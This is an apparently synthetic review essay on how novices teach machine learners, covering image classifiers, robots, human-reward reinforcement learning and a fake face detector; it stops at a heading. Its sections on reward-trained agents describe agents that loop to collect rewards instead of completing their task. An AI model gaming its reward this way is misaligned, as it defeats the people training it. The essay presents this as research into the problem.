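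The algorithms used this advice in different ways. One, a form of naive Bayes, raised the starting weight of a suggested word, much as EluciDebug does. Another, which Das and colleagues developed, fits a separate small model for each new message, giving more weight to training messages whose topic matches the suggested words in the new one. If someone has marked "shuttle" as a space word, the model for a new message containing "shuttle" will draw more on the training messages about space. A poor suggestion changes how much each training message counts but doesn't remove any of them.

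These two algorithms, and a third based on support vector machines, all classified new messages significantly better with the participants' suggestions than without them. The gains were as much as ten percentage points smaller than with the ideal suggestions. This is another clear counterexample to the strong claim, because the participants knew nothing about the algorithms.

The results were less consistent when the algorithms also learned from many unlabelled messages. The extended version of Das and colleagues' own algorithm still benefited from the suggestions. Another algorithm, which had done well with ideal suggestions, did worse with the participants' suggestions than a plain support vector machine that ignored them. A third did worst, because the suggestions were its only source of guidance. Das and colleagues explain that advice that does not fit the structure of the data can worsen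 an algorithm's wrong assumptions about unlabelled messages.

So the same words from the same people could help or harm depending on the learner that received them. This supports the first step of the argument for understanding, that the effect of feedback depends on the update rule. But here the designers who chose the algorithm were the ones who needed to understand the rule, and they could protect users from many of the users' mistakes.

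The participants also could not overfit by repeatedly adjusting their advice to a small sample, because they gave it in one session without seeing any predictions or scores. An interactive system may lose some of this protection because it usually shows people the result of each change. In an earlier experiment by Stumpf, Sullivan and colleagues, keyword feedback that the system used in real time improved accuracy, but there were often problems during an unstable period at the start.

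## An image recogniser and a puzzle robot taught by novices

Das and colleagues' participants told a classifier directly which words to look for. When people teach with photographs or demonstrations, the learner has to infer which properties of the examples matter, and it may settle on ones the teacher never noticed. In *Crowdsourcing the Perception of Machine Teaching*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2020) studied how people choose such examples by having 100 online workers train image classifiers with their phones. About half did not know what machine learning does, and only one reported extensive knowledge of it.

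### Ninety photographs of three objects

Each worker chose three similar objects at home, such as spice jars or cereal boxes, and took 30 photographs of each. Hong and colleagues asked the workers to use these to train a classifier that would recognise the objects "anywhere, anytime, for anyone". The workers tested it with 15 new photographs, then trained it again from scratch with another 90. The researchers promised bonuses for passing a secret test of robustness, but they only checked that the photographs were usable.

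The classifier was a neural network already trained on a large collection of labelled pictures to recognise everyday things. Ninety photographs could be enough because the program kept the layers that detect edges, colours and shapes, and retrained only the last layer, which chooses among the three objects.

In the first round, 77 workers varied their photographs in some way. Sixty-five changed the distance, 63 the viewpoint, 39 the background and 19 the lighting, but only 11 changed all four. The other 23 workers varied nothing. Five of them said afterwards that photographs should be consistent, and one described the aim as "Keeping the pictures the same."

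This belief is partly true, because a classifier does best when its training photographs resemble the ones it will classify later. But if those later photographs will vary, the training photographs have to vary too. It also helps to treat all the objects alike, but 47 workers varied something for only one or two of the three objects.

### Why near-identical photographs mislead a classifier

Suppose someone always photographs paprika on a dark stove and cumin on a white counter. The classifier uses two clues, the jar's label and the background. The label clue is +1 for paprika and −1 for cumin. The background clue is +2 for dark and −2 for white, because the background fills more of the picture. The classifier multiplies each clue by a weight, adds the results, and outputs "paprika" if the total is positive.

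If both weights start at zero, a standard training method raises each in proportion to the size of its clue, so they might end up as 1 for the label and 2 for the background. A training photograph of paprika then scores 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. The same jar on the white counter scores 1 × 1 + 2 × (−2) = −3, so the classifier identifies it as cumin. More photographs of the same two scenes would only make the classifier more confident. If the person photographs both jars in both places, the background no longer separates them, so its weight stays at zero and the classifier can use only the label.

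New angles cause a similar problem. Thirty photographs of the front of a jar contain no information about the back, so the classifier will match the back to whichever object it most resembles.

*Co-ML*, a 2023 study of people building classifiers in teams, gives a real example. One team's photographs showed hands only with the orange, and the team's classifier called anything held in a hand an orange. The team responded by adding photographs of every object with hands in them. One of Hong and colleagues' workers suspected a similar fault, that the black stove behind the curry looked like the black cap of the cumin.

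Most workers had little chance of noticing such faults, because their test photographs varied even less than their training photographs. Thirty workers varied nothing in the test, and only 21 changed the background. The 22 workers who said they would change nothing had an average F1 score of 0.98 on their own tests, so they had no reason to think anything was wrong. Another 22 planned to add variety, and 13 of them introduced a new kind of variation. But overall, fewer workers varied the background in the second round, and the average F1 score rose only from 0.746 to 0.749.

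These scores cannot show how much training on near-identical photographs harmed the classifiers. Everyone had different objects, so Hong and colleagues could not give all the classifiers the same test, and a classifier trained on unvaried photographs can score misleadingly well if the test photographs are also unvaried. The study is good evidence of what people believe and do, but the main reason to think that near-identical photographs harm the model is how classifiers work.

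### Expecting the machine to reason like a person

Many workers assumed that the classifier would read the packaging. One described it as "recognizing the different cereals by name". It could not read, but the belief probably did little harm, because it led people to photograph logos and labels, which are often the most distinctive parts of a package. A wrong mental model can therefore produce good examples. This one would be more likely to cause trouble if two boxes differed only in a small printed word.

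Four workers photographed both a package and its contents, such as a jar and the cinnamon powder inside it. Hong and colleagues think these workers overestimated the machine's ability to reason. But photographing both may also have been sensible, since a classifier needs pictures of the powder if it will have to recognise it. *Collaborative Machine Learning Model Building with Families Using Co-ML* (2023) similarly gives whole and cut fruit as an example of useful variety.

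Dwivedi, Gandhi and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Machine Teaching with Children*, found similar beliefs among 14 children aged 7 to 13. The children used a webcam and Google's Teachable Machine website to train an image classifier to recognise origami shapes. Three moved the shapes in waves, and one said the classifier "did better with motion". The classifier processed only still images, so it could not recognise movement, but the waving may have helped by showing the shapes from more angles.

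Many of the children's classifiers had learned the wrong thing. One 13-year-old's blue coat triggered the class he had meant for a blue origami shape. He ducked out of the picture and took new examples, which then contained more of the background, and he blamed the remaining errors on the light. Other children had trained with their own faces in view. They discovered the problem when they swapped classifiers and a partner's face confused the one they had trained. One boy solved this by covering the camera with coloured stickers, but his classifier then recognised only colours.

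The children had adults beside them asking questions, and Dwivedi and colleagues did not measure the classifiers' accuracy on a common test. Still, swapping gave the children, unlike Hong and colleagues' workers, a test that differed from their training examples in ways they had not planned.

Children also tend to suggest adding more examples to fix errors. In *Exploring AI Problem Formulation with Children via Teachable Machines* (2024), five children proposed this, while another expected no errors because "it knows everything". More examples help only if they add something new, and one child did say that hers would be "different".

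### Musicians who learned by using the system

Practice helped the people studied in *Human Model Evaluation in Interactive Supervised Learning* (Fiebrink, Cook and Trueman, 2011) much more. They used Wekinator, a program that learns to turn gestures into sounds or labels. Seven composers built new instruments with it over ten weeks, and 21 students each built two musical systems for a course. A professional cellist trained eight classifiers to recognise aspects of her bowing, such as speed and direction, from sensors on the bow. None of these people had much experience of machine learning, and the program gave no hints about it.

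Ten students said they had learned to give clearer examples, for instance by tilting a motion sensor all the way instead of halfway. Some worked out that each gesture needed about the same number of examples, which the course had not taught. The cellist learned to vary the string, speed and bow position when a distinction was easy for the classifier. When it was hard, she began by keeping these constant, so that the examples differed only in what she wanted to teach. Many of Hong and colleagues' workers misjudged when to vary their examples and when to keep them consistent.

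Several conditions made this possible. Retraining usually took a few seconds, so people saw the effect of new examples at once. They could test the model with any gesture, including ones they suspected it would get wrong. They were going to perform with the finished systems, so they knew which gestures mattered and could hear when a result was bad.

The composers and students could also change their goals. Twelve students changed their minds about which gestures to use, either because their first choice failed or because the model did something unexpectedly useful with another. It is easier to succeed when you can adapt to the model instead of correcting it, but a nurse training a model to predict diabetes can't change the goal.

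Testing by hand also revealed faults that a standard accuracy measure did not detect. Fiebrink and colleagues compared the cellist's ratings of successive models with the models' cross-validation accuracy on her own examples. In four of the six tasks with enough versions to compare, she tended to rate more accurate models lower (correlations of −0.44 to −0.74).

In one of these tasks, every example of one class had the wrong label at first. The classifier reproduced the mistake and scored well, because the test examples contained it too. In others, the cellist had probably changed something else along with the bowing she meant to teach, such as the string she was playing, and the classifier had learned that instead. She noticed these faults when she played, fixed them, and eventually gave the models for all four tasks 10 out of 10.

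These findings come from logs, ratings and users' own accounts. Fiebrink and colleagues did not test anyone's mental model or compare their users with people who could not experiment. The findings therefore show that users learned to give better examples, but not how well they understood the algorithms.

In *Intuitiveness in Active Teaching*, Göpfert, Kuhl and colleagues (2021) measured more objectively what people learn from using a program. They had 800 online workers teach a program the coloured regions of 12 maps, with eight clicks per map, but did not explain how the program learned. Each click gave the program one point and its colour, and the worker immediately saw the program's new boundaries and the percentage of the map it got right.

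Half the workers taught a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives every spot the colour of the closest taught point. The others taught a decision tree, which divides the map with horizontal and vertical lines. Both groups did better overall than random choice, but only those teaching the nearest-neighbour classifier clearly improved relative to it with practice. If the map showed the points they had already taught, they beat random choice from the second map onwards instead of the seventh.

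A new point changes a nearest-neighbour classifier's predictions only near that point, but it can move a decision tree's boundary across much of the map, which probably makes the tree harder to figure out. How much people learn from using a system therefore depends on the learner and on what they can see of it. This may be why users of AuPair, the music recommender, learned so little in five days.

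### A puzzle robot and its teachers' intentions

A system can also alert people when their teaching has not had the intended effect. Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, tested this idea with 150 people and a virtual robot. The robot had to fill a three-by-three grid with tokens in three colours, three shapes and three sizes. As in sudoku, no colour, shape or size could appear twice in a row or column.

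The robot could solve the puzzle once it had the right concepts, which people taught it by showing it three tokens at a time. If all three shared a property, such as being blue, it learned that property. If all three differed in colour, it learned the concept "unique colours", and the same went for shape and size. If two tokens were blue and one was red, it learned nothing about colour.

People had up to 25 demonstrations. With each one, they typed what they meant to teach in at most ten words. The robot never received this text. A separate "supervisor" program passed it to a language model, ChatGPT 4 Turbo, with a list of the concepts the robot could learn, and the language model picked out the ones the person intended. The program then calculated the Mental Model Mismatch Score:

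mismatch = 1 − (number of learned concepts that the person intended) / (number of concepts learned)

If the robot learned nothing, the score was 1. Some examples show how the formula works:

| What the person meant to teach | What the robot learned | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Unique colours | Unique colours | 0 |
| Unique colours | Unique colours and "small" | 0.5 |
| Large tokens | "Small" | 1 |
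| Unique shapes and unique colours | Unique colours | 0 |

The last row shows a weakness in the formula, which gives a perfect score even though half of the lesson failed. Richter and colleagues give 0.5 for such a case, the result of dividing by the number of *intended* concepts, so it is unclear which calculation their program used.

The score also measures something narrower than a mental model. A person who wrongly thinks the robot learns from the typed text might write "blue", show three blue tokens, and still get a score of 0.

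Richter and colleagues compared three groups of 50 people. The first group got feedback based on the average mismatch over all their demonstrations so far. The second was told only whether the last demonstration had taught the robot anything. The third got no feedback from the supervisor. After every fifth demonstration, all three groups saw the robot fill in the grid with what it had learned.

| Average result | Mismatch feedback | Taught anything or not | No feedback |
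|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts taught, out of 13 | 10.52 | 9.54 | 8.88 |
| "I have a correct mental model" of how the robot learns (1 to 5) | 2.06 | 2.24 | 2.28 |
| "I was frustrated" (1 to 5) | 4.56 | 4.28 | 4.48 |

The group with mismatch feedback clearly taught more than the group with none (p = .003). Its advantage over the group with simpler feedback is uncertain. Richter and colleagues report p < .05 for that comparison, but they used a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the expected direction. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about .10.

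Mismatch feedback did not make people feel that they understood the robot better. Richter and colleagues still conclude that it improved understanding, because the people who received it improved faster as teachers. But this assumes that better teaching comes from better understanding, which is what has to be shown. Testing how well people could predict the robot's behaviour would have given better evidence of understanding than either their teaching or their own sense of how well they understood it.

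The mismatch score may have worked by stopping people from drawing the wrong lesson from an accidental success. Someone who tries to teach "large" and happens to teach "small" is encouraged by the simpler feedback but discouraged by the mismatch score. With the score, they can try something else without working out the robot's rule.

People without feedback still taught the robot 68% of the concepts, but chance could account for most of this, so it is weak evidence against the strong claim that feedback is useful only when people understand the learner. If the robot learns everything that a demonstration fits, 25 random sets of three tokens would teach about eight of the 12 concepts described above. Someone who knew the rule could teach all 12 in five demonstrations. The robot's teachers could therefore do fairly well with almost no understanding, but they still fell far short of what an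 informed teacher could do.

### Training novices to demonstrate movements

In *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill*, Zhu, Sun and Howard (2024) tried to improve the teachers directly. They ran one experiment with a simulated robot arm and one with a real arm, each with 32 people who had no background in robotics. Participants saw the arm's position on a screen and drew an arrow to show how it should move or how hard to push it. The robot generalised from these arrows using ridge regression, which penalises large slopes.

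Participants practised teaching the arm to reach a point over eight rounds. After each demonstration, half of them saw the correct arrow beside their own, while the others did not. Everyone also taught the arm to reach a line before and after the practice. The researchers measured how far the robot's learned settings were from the correct ones.

| Fall in the robot's error, trained group | Simulated arm | Real arm | Average |
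|---|---|---|---|
| Practised skill, with correct arrows still shown | 69.40% | 88.26% | 78.83% |
| Practised skill, without them | 51.47% | about 76% | about 64% |
| New skill, without them | 50.03% | 77.34% | 63.69% |

The 76% is an estimate from the average changes that Zhu and colleagues report. Their headline gain of 78.83% comes from the last practice round, when people could still see the correct arrows. Without the arrows, people gained about as much on the practised skill as on the new one. The untrained group showed no comparable improvement.

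The two skills were very similar, so the transfer is less impressive than it looks. With the real arm, the correct movement was always a fifth of the distance to the target, whether the target was a point or a line. Untrained people tended to draw long arrows towards the target, and when the robot did badly they changed the direction but not the length. Someone who had learned to draw short arrows in proportion to the distance would do well on both skills without knowing anything about ridge regression. The correct arrows also showed people what movement the researchers wanted, which is knowledge of the task more than of the learner.

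The same group's later experiment provides stronger evidence of transfer. For *Training Humans to Teach Robots* (2026), Sun, Zhu and Howard first used scripted demonstrations to find out which kind suited their robot. It learned to grasp objects from 30 demonstrations at a time, all of them successful. The trained robot grasped the object in 87.5% of attempts when the demonstrations followed similar paths with the same grip and pace, but in 10% or less when the path, grip or pace varied.

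They then trained ten novices to demonstrate consistently, using a headset that displayed a corridor to move through, the right places to grip, and a speed limit. Ten others practised without these guides. Afterwards everyone gave new demonstrations without guides, and the researchers trained a new robot policy on each person's set:

| Robot's success rate | Trained teachers | Untrained teachers |
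|---|---|---|
| Practised block, before training | 14% | 17% |
| Practised block, after training | 75% | 15% |
| Different block, after training | 91% | 25% |
| Placing two objects in a bowl, in order | 55% | 0% |
| Steering around an obstacle, two months later | 48.5% | 24.5% |
| Picking up five kinds of fruit, two months later | 84.6% | 45.6% |

Each group had only ten people, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the differences are large and lasted for two months without further practice. The study also measured results by what the robot could do, which most of the studies so far did not.

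### Technique or understanding

Neither experiment on robot movements tested what the teachers understood. The trained teachers may have realised that varied movements make it harder for the robot to learn. They may equally have picked up a steady way of moving, much as people learn neat handwriting, and used it again in the task with fruit. Their demonstrations became more uniform, which fits both explanations. *Training People to Reward Robots* (2025), by Sun, Zhu and Howard, applied similar training to rewards and leaves the same question open.

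If technique is enough, the argument for understanding supports only the narrower conclusion that people have to give feedback that suits the learner. They can find out what suits it by understanding the learner, by trial and error, as Fiebrink and colleagues' musicians did, or by being taught by someone who has already studied it. If "understanding" means a structural mental model, the training experiments count against the strong claim, because people could have followed the arrows and corridors without one. The experiments don't settle the weak claim, that understanding makes feedback more useful, because nobody checked whether the training improved people's mental models.

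Teachers who know only a technique are at a disadvantage when the learner changes. Consistency helped Sun and colleagues' robot, but it leaves an image classifier unable to recognise a jar on a different counter. Even for the robot, consistency was useful only within limits, since its starting position varied and it could learn two routes around the obstacle when people demonstrated both. A teacher who knew why consistency helped would have some basis for deciding when to abandon it. Researchers could test this by asking trained demonstrators to teach a second learner that needs variety, and comparing those who had only practised the technique with those who had also learned the reason for it. Sun and colleagues list other learners as future work.

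## Agents trained with rewards from human teachers

The novices who trained robot arms demonstrated movements, but people can also teach by giving rewards. In reinforcement learning, the learner, usually called an agent, chooses its own actions and receives numerical rewards for them. A programmer normally writes a formula for the reward, but a person watching the agent can supply it instead. Even pressing a button for "good" or "bad" can require knowledge of the learner, because people often mean something by a reward that the agent cannot detect. In some experiments, this kept agents from learning their task.

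### How an agent adds up rewards

A reinforcement learner looks for the behaviour that brings the most reward in total, but counts later rewards for less. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less. A series of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on is worth

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ...

A reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now is worth about 0.35 with a discount factor of 0.9. If the discount factor is 0, only the next reward counts.

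Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate of this total, Q(s, a), for each action a in each situation s. After an action brings reward r and leads to a new situation s′, the agent updates its estimate:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × best Q in s′)

The learning rate, α, sets how far the estimate moves. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but it may sometimes explore by trying another at random. The formula includes a teacher's reward as r but doesn't represent what the teacher meant by it.

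### Teaching a simulated robot to bake

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to train Sophie, a simulated robot, to bake a cake. Sophie had to mix flour and eggs in a bowl, move the batter to a tray, and put the tray in the oven. Participants used the mouse to send rewards between −1 and 1 whenever they liked. They could also click on an object to show that a reward was about it, but the Q-learning algorithm treated these rewards like any others.

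The instructions described the rewards as feedback, but many people used them to suggest what Sophie should do next. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf. An empty bowl on a shelf gives no reason for praise, so Thomaz and colleagues conclude that these people were pointing out what to pick up. The algorithm could not use such hints. If Sophie had just put down the spoon, a reward meant as "take the bowl next" raised the algorithm's estimate for putting down the spoon.

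Almost 70% of the rewards were positive, and most people favoured positive rewards even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie did little right. Some people thought Sophie would learn better from encouragement. Others may have given up on negative rewards because Sophie did not visibly react to them.

People gave more rewards as training went on, though the researchers had expected fewer. In interviews, participants said they had realised that their feedback helped even when Sophie did not respond immediately. Many also stopped attaching rewards to objects because it "did not seem to be working", which was correct. So people's mental models seem to have improved with use, though this is inferred from their behaviour and their own accounts. The improvement would have been more useful earlier, because a Q-learner benefits more from early rewards than from late ones.

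All but one of the participants taught Sophie to bake the cake, despite misunderstanding how it used their rewards. This is weak evidence against the claim that feedback is useful only when people understand the learner, because participants could train for as long as they liked, they had more experience of machine learning than most people, and the program penalised disasters such as putting the eggs in the oven. The study also had no untaught agent for comparison.

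### Why an agent might never reach its goal

Misunderstood rewards can do more than slow an agent down. Suppose a teacher wants an agent to walk to a goal two steps away, where the task ends. The teacher gives +1 for each step towards the goal and −0.5 for each step back. With a discount factor of 0.9, walking straight to the goal gives a total discounted reward of 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9.

The agent could also step forward, step back, and repeat this forever. The first pair of steps is worth 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. Each later pair starts two steps after the previous one, so it is worth 0.9² = 0.81 times as much. The total is 0.55 / (1 − 0.81), or about 2.9. An agent that maximises its reward will therefore never finish the task.

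| Reward for a step back | Discount factor | Value of going to the goal | Value of stepping back and forth |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| −1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, any penalty above 0.71 would stop the loop. With a penalty of 0.5, the agent gains from looping only if the discount factor is above about 0.82. A teacher who knows neither figure can still prevent the loop by making the penalty for a step back equal to the reward for a step forward, which in this example works for any discount factor below 1. But this would only occur to a teacher who thought of the agent as collecting rewards. A teacher who uses rewards to mean "that was right" would think a mild penalty for a step back was clear.

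### Training virtual dogs

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) used such loops to find out which way people think. Participants trained virtual dogs to walk home through a garden of nine tiles. The correct route took four steps, up one side and along the top, and avoided the flowerbeds.

In the first experiment, 39 online workers each watched 24 dogs take one step. They responded to each step on a scale from an electric shock (−1) through scolding and praise to treats (+1). Thirty-six workers gave feedback that would let a dog benefit from repeatedly walking at least one loop, judging by their own answers about which mixtures of shocks, scolding, praise and treats a dog would like. One six-step round trip, up the path and back through the flowerbeds, gave a dog an average total reward of 1.20.

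Workers gave rewards and punishments in different ways. Fifteen rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones. Another 16 tended to reward any step onto the path, even one leading away from the house. Ho and colleagues had not predicted this pattern, which also creates loops.

In the second set of experiments, people trained one dog whose behaviour improved on a fixed schedule, whatever feedback they gave. They rewarded it less as it improved, but after two perfect days the six-step round trip would still have earned it an average of 0.67. After seven perfect days in a longer version, that average was no longer clearly above zero, though people still rewarded the correct steps along the way. In the shorter version, all 37 participants rated their own training of the dog above the midpoint of a seven-point scale, although their feedback had no effect on its behaviour.

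The third set used agents that really learned. In each of three experiments, 180 people trained one of six kinds of agent for ten "days" of up to ten steps. Four kinds maximised reward. The other two treated each reward as evidence about which behaviour the teacher wanted. For example, if teachers reward right steps 90% of the time and wrong ones 30% of the time, each reward triples the odds that a step was right. Agents of these two kinds gain nothing by going round in circles to collect more rewards.

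People taught all six kinds of agent to stay on the path. They also taught the agents that treated rewards as evidence to go home, but often failed to teach this to the agents that maximised reward, which tended to walk back and forth collecting rewards. The better an agent was at maximising reward, the harder it generally was to teach. People did not respond by cutting the rewards for steps along the path, and in two of the experiments they gave some of the reward-maximising agents slightly more.

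Every kind of agent learned the task from a simulated teacher that rewarded only entering the house and punished stepping backwards or into the flowerbeds, so the task was not too hard. For agents that maximise reward, then, the strong claim is nearly true, although even these agents learned part of the task from people's feedback.

Ho and colleagues inferred participants' assumptions from their feedback and did not test their mental models. Some participants may have realised that the dog was collecting praise but not known what to change. The agents also looked like dogs, or like a child in one experiment, and people may expect a dog or a child to understand what praise means more readily than a machine would.

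### Changing the teacher or the learner

One remedy is to teach people how the agent uses rewards. In the two-step example, a single rule about penalties would be enough. Ho and colleagues did not try this, and they note that people who understand reinforcement learning also create loops by mistake. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for moving towards a goal without penalising it for moving away, and it rode in circles. Knowing the theory evidently doesn't guarantee that someone will foresee what a particular set of rewards will do.

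The other remedy is to build agents that use rewards as people intend them. TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, learns to predict how much a person would reward each action and takes the action with the highest predicted reward. It ignores later rewards, as if its discount factor were 0. One step from the goal, it compares a predicted reward of +1 for going forward with −0.5 for going back, and goes forward.

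Suppose the teacher gives a reward only at the goal, as a textbook might advise. With a discount factor of 0.9, an ordinary agent learns that the first of the two steps is worth 0.9. The short-sighted TAMER agent learns nothing about that step, because no reward follows it directly. TAMER also doesn't help a teacher who gives +1 for every step onto the path in either direction, because forward and backward steps then look equally good.

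COACH, which James MacGlashan and colleagues presented in 2017, treats feedback as relative to the agent's current behaviour. A positive number means that an action was better than what the agent usually does in that situation, so COACH makes the action more likely. A negative number makes it less likely, and zero changes nothing. In the two-step example, a teacher might praise a step forward while the agent is still unreliable, then stop once it always goes forward. An agent that took the missing praise as a reward of zero would lower its estimate of the step's value, whereas COACH would make no change. Participants in the dog experiments behaved roughly as COACH assumes, giving smaller rewards as the dog improved, though they did not stop altogether.

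Designers can also give people another way to express what they mean. In a follow-up also called *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) changed Sophie to accept guidance about its next action. In a second user study, Sophie learned significantly better on several measures.

This second remedy weakens the claim that users must understand the learner. A person who believes that a reward means "that was right" has an unsound mental model of an agent that maximises reward, but a roughly sound one of COACH, because the designers changed the learner to fit that belief instead of teaching the person. A defender of the claim could reply that the user's mental model still has to be correct. Designers can meet that requirement without giving users an explanation or a lesson, but they need to understand users, much as the designers in Das and colleagues' study had to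 choose an algorithm that could tolerate poor advice. They also have to allow for differences among users, since a learner that suits people who reward correct steps may not suit those who reward every step on the path.

### Testing both remedies

In *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested versions of both remedies, using results from 749 people. The dog now started on the last of four tiles in a row, beside its door, and people had to teach it to head for the door from every tile. They had to lure it away from the door before they could teach it to come back. Each person trained three dogs, with up to 40 steps for each.

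Four kinds of dog used Q-learning with a high learning rate (0.9) and different discount factors. Two others judged each action only by either the sum or the average of the feedback they had received for it. Everyone could see the dog's current preferences and plans. As they moved the feedback slider, some people also saw how each possible reward would change those preferences.

| Kind of dog | Dogs trained successfully, with preview | Without preview |
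|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, discount factor 0 | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Q-learning, discount factor 0.1 | 47.1% | 46.5% |
| Q-learning, discount factor 0.45 | 36.9% | 35.2% |
| Q-learning, discount factor 0.9 | 21.9% | 24.6% |
| Sum of feedback | 30.1% | 33.3% |
| Average of feedback | 26.7% | 26.3% |

People succeeded about twice as often with the most short-sighted Q-learners as with the most far-sighted ones. Yet Chuang and colleagues proved that a teacher who knew everything about the learner could train every Q-learner equally fast, in about 11 steps on average, so the far-sighted ones were harder only for teachers who could not work out what effect their rewards would have.

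The preview made no significant difference to success (p = .42). Among people who succeeded, those with the preview needed about two fewer steps, out of 20 to 25. This comes close to testing the weak claim, because everyone used the same learners and controls, and only some had the preview. The result suggests that understanding the learner makes feedback slightly more efficient. But Chuang and colleagues did not check whether the preview improved anyone's mental model. The preview also showed only the immediate effect of one reward, while the difficulty lay in planning a series of them.

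The dogs that used the sum or average of their feedback did poorly, although similar agents had been the easiest to teach in Ho and colleagues' experiments. A likely reason is that old rewards count as much as new ones. If a teacher has given a dog +1 three times for going left from a tile, to lure it away from the door, and now wants it to go right, the first −1 for going left cuts the sum from 3 to 2 and the average from 1 to 0.5. The dog still prefers left, and both figures become negative only after the fourth −1. For the Q-learner with a discount factor of 0, the first −1 changes the estimate from 0.999 to about −0.8, and the dog turns round at once. A learner that treats rewards as comments on its actions can therefore still be hard to teach if the teacher has to change which action to reward.

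The success rates are somewhat doubtful. Chuang and colleagues excluded 203 of 2,247 dogs because people had trained them in fewer steps than the perfect teacher's average, which they attributed to luck. But a perfect teacher would beat its own average about half the time, so they probably excluded some good teaching as well. If these quick successes were more common with some kinds of dog than others, removing them also distorted the comparison.

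### What people infer from watching an agent

A teacher's next reward depends partly on what the agent seems to have learned. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) studied how people judge an agent's learning when they watch it but don't teach it. After nine exploratory interviews, they showed 34 online participants videos of two simulated robots at early, middle and late stages of training. One robot was learning to clean a room without breaking vases, and the other was learning to push a box of medicine across a table.

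In the 816 written answers, participants described the robots much as people describe each other, writing about their goals, what they knew, how they made decisions and how they learned. In the interviews, one person thought the agent wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although its rewards did not include safety. Only eight answers in the main study explicitly mentioned machine learning, even though everyone had read a short introduction to reinforcement learning. The questions may have encouraged participants to use human terms, since they asked directly about the robot's goals, knowledge and decisions.

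The same participants also described how they would help the robots. In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) sorted these 204 answers into five kinds of help, only one of which was rewards and punishments. People also wanted to correct a movement, demonstrate the task, give information such as a map of the room, or leave the robot alone. Someone who has only a reward button may try to express all of this with it, as Sophie's teachers did when they rewarded an empty bowl.

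In *Grounding Insight*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) searched participants' answers for misunderstandings that could affect teaching. Some participants mistook exploration for aimlessness or a failure to learn, and made comments such as "It didn't learn anything". A teacher who believes this might tell a robot to try something else just as its attempts are starting to succeed.

Q-learning makes this mistake easy, because an agent can learn a lot before its behaviour changes. Suppose a robot starts ten steps from the only reward, and all its estimates start at zero. The first time it reaches the reward, only its estimate for the last step changes. Each later success also changes the estimate for the step before. The estimate for the first step doesn't change until the tenth success, and until then the robot may set off as randomly as ever.

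The researchers quote examples of the misunderstanding without counting them, so it is unclear how common it is. On average, participants' ratings of the robots' progress sped up and slowed down much as the real progress did. No participant taught a robot, so the study cannot show whether a wrong impression leads to worse feedback.

### Showing that an agent is learning

One way to correct such impressions is to make the learning visible. MIT Media Lab's *Sophie’s Kitchen*, a summary of the cake-baking research, suggests that an agent could look at the object it intends to use next. *Grounding Insight* proposes a signal for the learning itself. After each step, the agent calculates its prediction error:

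δ = r + γ × Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The signal, called Insight, is the average size of the agent's last five errors, whether positive or negative. Each error is the difference between what the agent expected from an action and what it now expects, given the reward and the new situation. If a robot gets an unexpected reward of 1 after four steps with no error, Insight rises to 0.2. The researchers hope people will understand the signal as an "aha" moment.

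The test used a simulated cleaning robot, which made 300 attempts at its task. Insight peaked early, before the robot began to earn rewards more often, and mostly faded as the robot's behaviour settled. Insight therefore revealed learning that an observer could not have seen in the robot's movements. It was strongest when the robot broke a vase, which the robot kept failing to predict because it rarely went near one.

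Hilpert and colleagues have not yet shown the signal to people, so its benefits for teachers are untested. Insight also measures how much an agent's estimates are changing, whether or not the agent is learning what the teacher wants. An agent learning how much praise it could collect by walking back and forth would also produce a strong signal, which might encourage its teacher to keep giving the same rewards.

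## A face detector that only appeared to learn from its users

A signal like Insight would show people that an agent is learning. Most systems have no such signal, so users have to judge from the system's mistakes and their general ideas about machines. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, studied these judgements with a simulated face detector that could not learn. The researchers prepared its results by hand, so they could control how accurate it seemed and whether it appeared to improve.

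### Correcting a detector that followed a script

Participants reviewed 90 photographs in three rounds of 30. In each round, 20 photographs showed people and the others showed things such as animals or empty scenery. The detector had supposedly drawn a box around every face it found. In 18 of the 90 photographs, it had missed a face or put a box around something else. For some participants, its accuracy rose from 70% in the first round to 90% in the last. For others it fell from 90% to 70%, and for the rest it stayed at 80%.

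About half of the 153 online workers corrected the errors by deleting wrong boxes and drawing missing ones. The researchers told them the detector would learn from these corrections between rounds, and had them wait 45 seconds each time while it supposedly did. The other workers only marked each result as right or wrong, and were told their answers would go to the researchers afterwards.

People who made corrections trusted the detector less and gave lower estimates of its accuracy than people who did not, whichever script it followed (both p < .01). The difference in trust was a little under half a standard deviation. Honeycutt and colleagues had expected people who made corrections to gain trust in a detector that improved and lose trust in one that did not, as EluciDebug's principle that feedback should visibly count would suggest.

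These people could still tell whether the detector was getting better or worse, about as well as everyone else. The detector used nobody's input, but those who saw it improve agreed more strongly than those who saw no change that it had used their input correctly.

Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that users remember the detector's failures better than its successes because redrawing a wrong box takes longer than confirming a good one. Users may also have found the work annoying.

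But only the people who made corrections believed the detector was learning. Someone who expects a system to improve may judge its next mistakes more harshly, so this belief could have lowered their estimates even if the extra work had no effect.

### Separating the work from the belief

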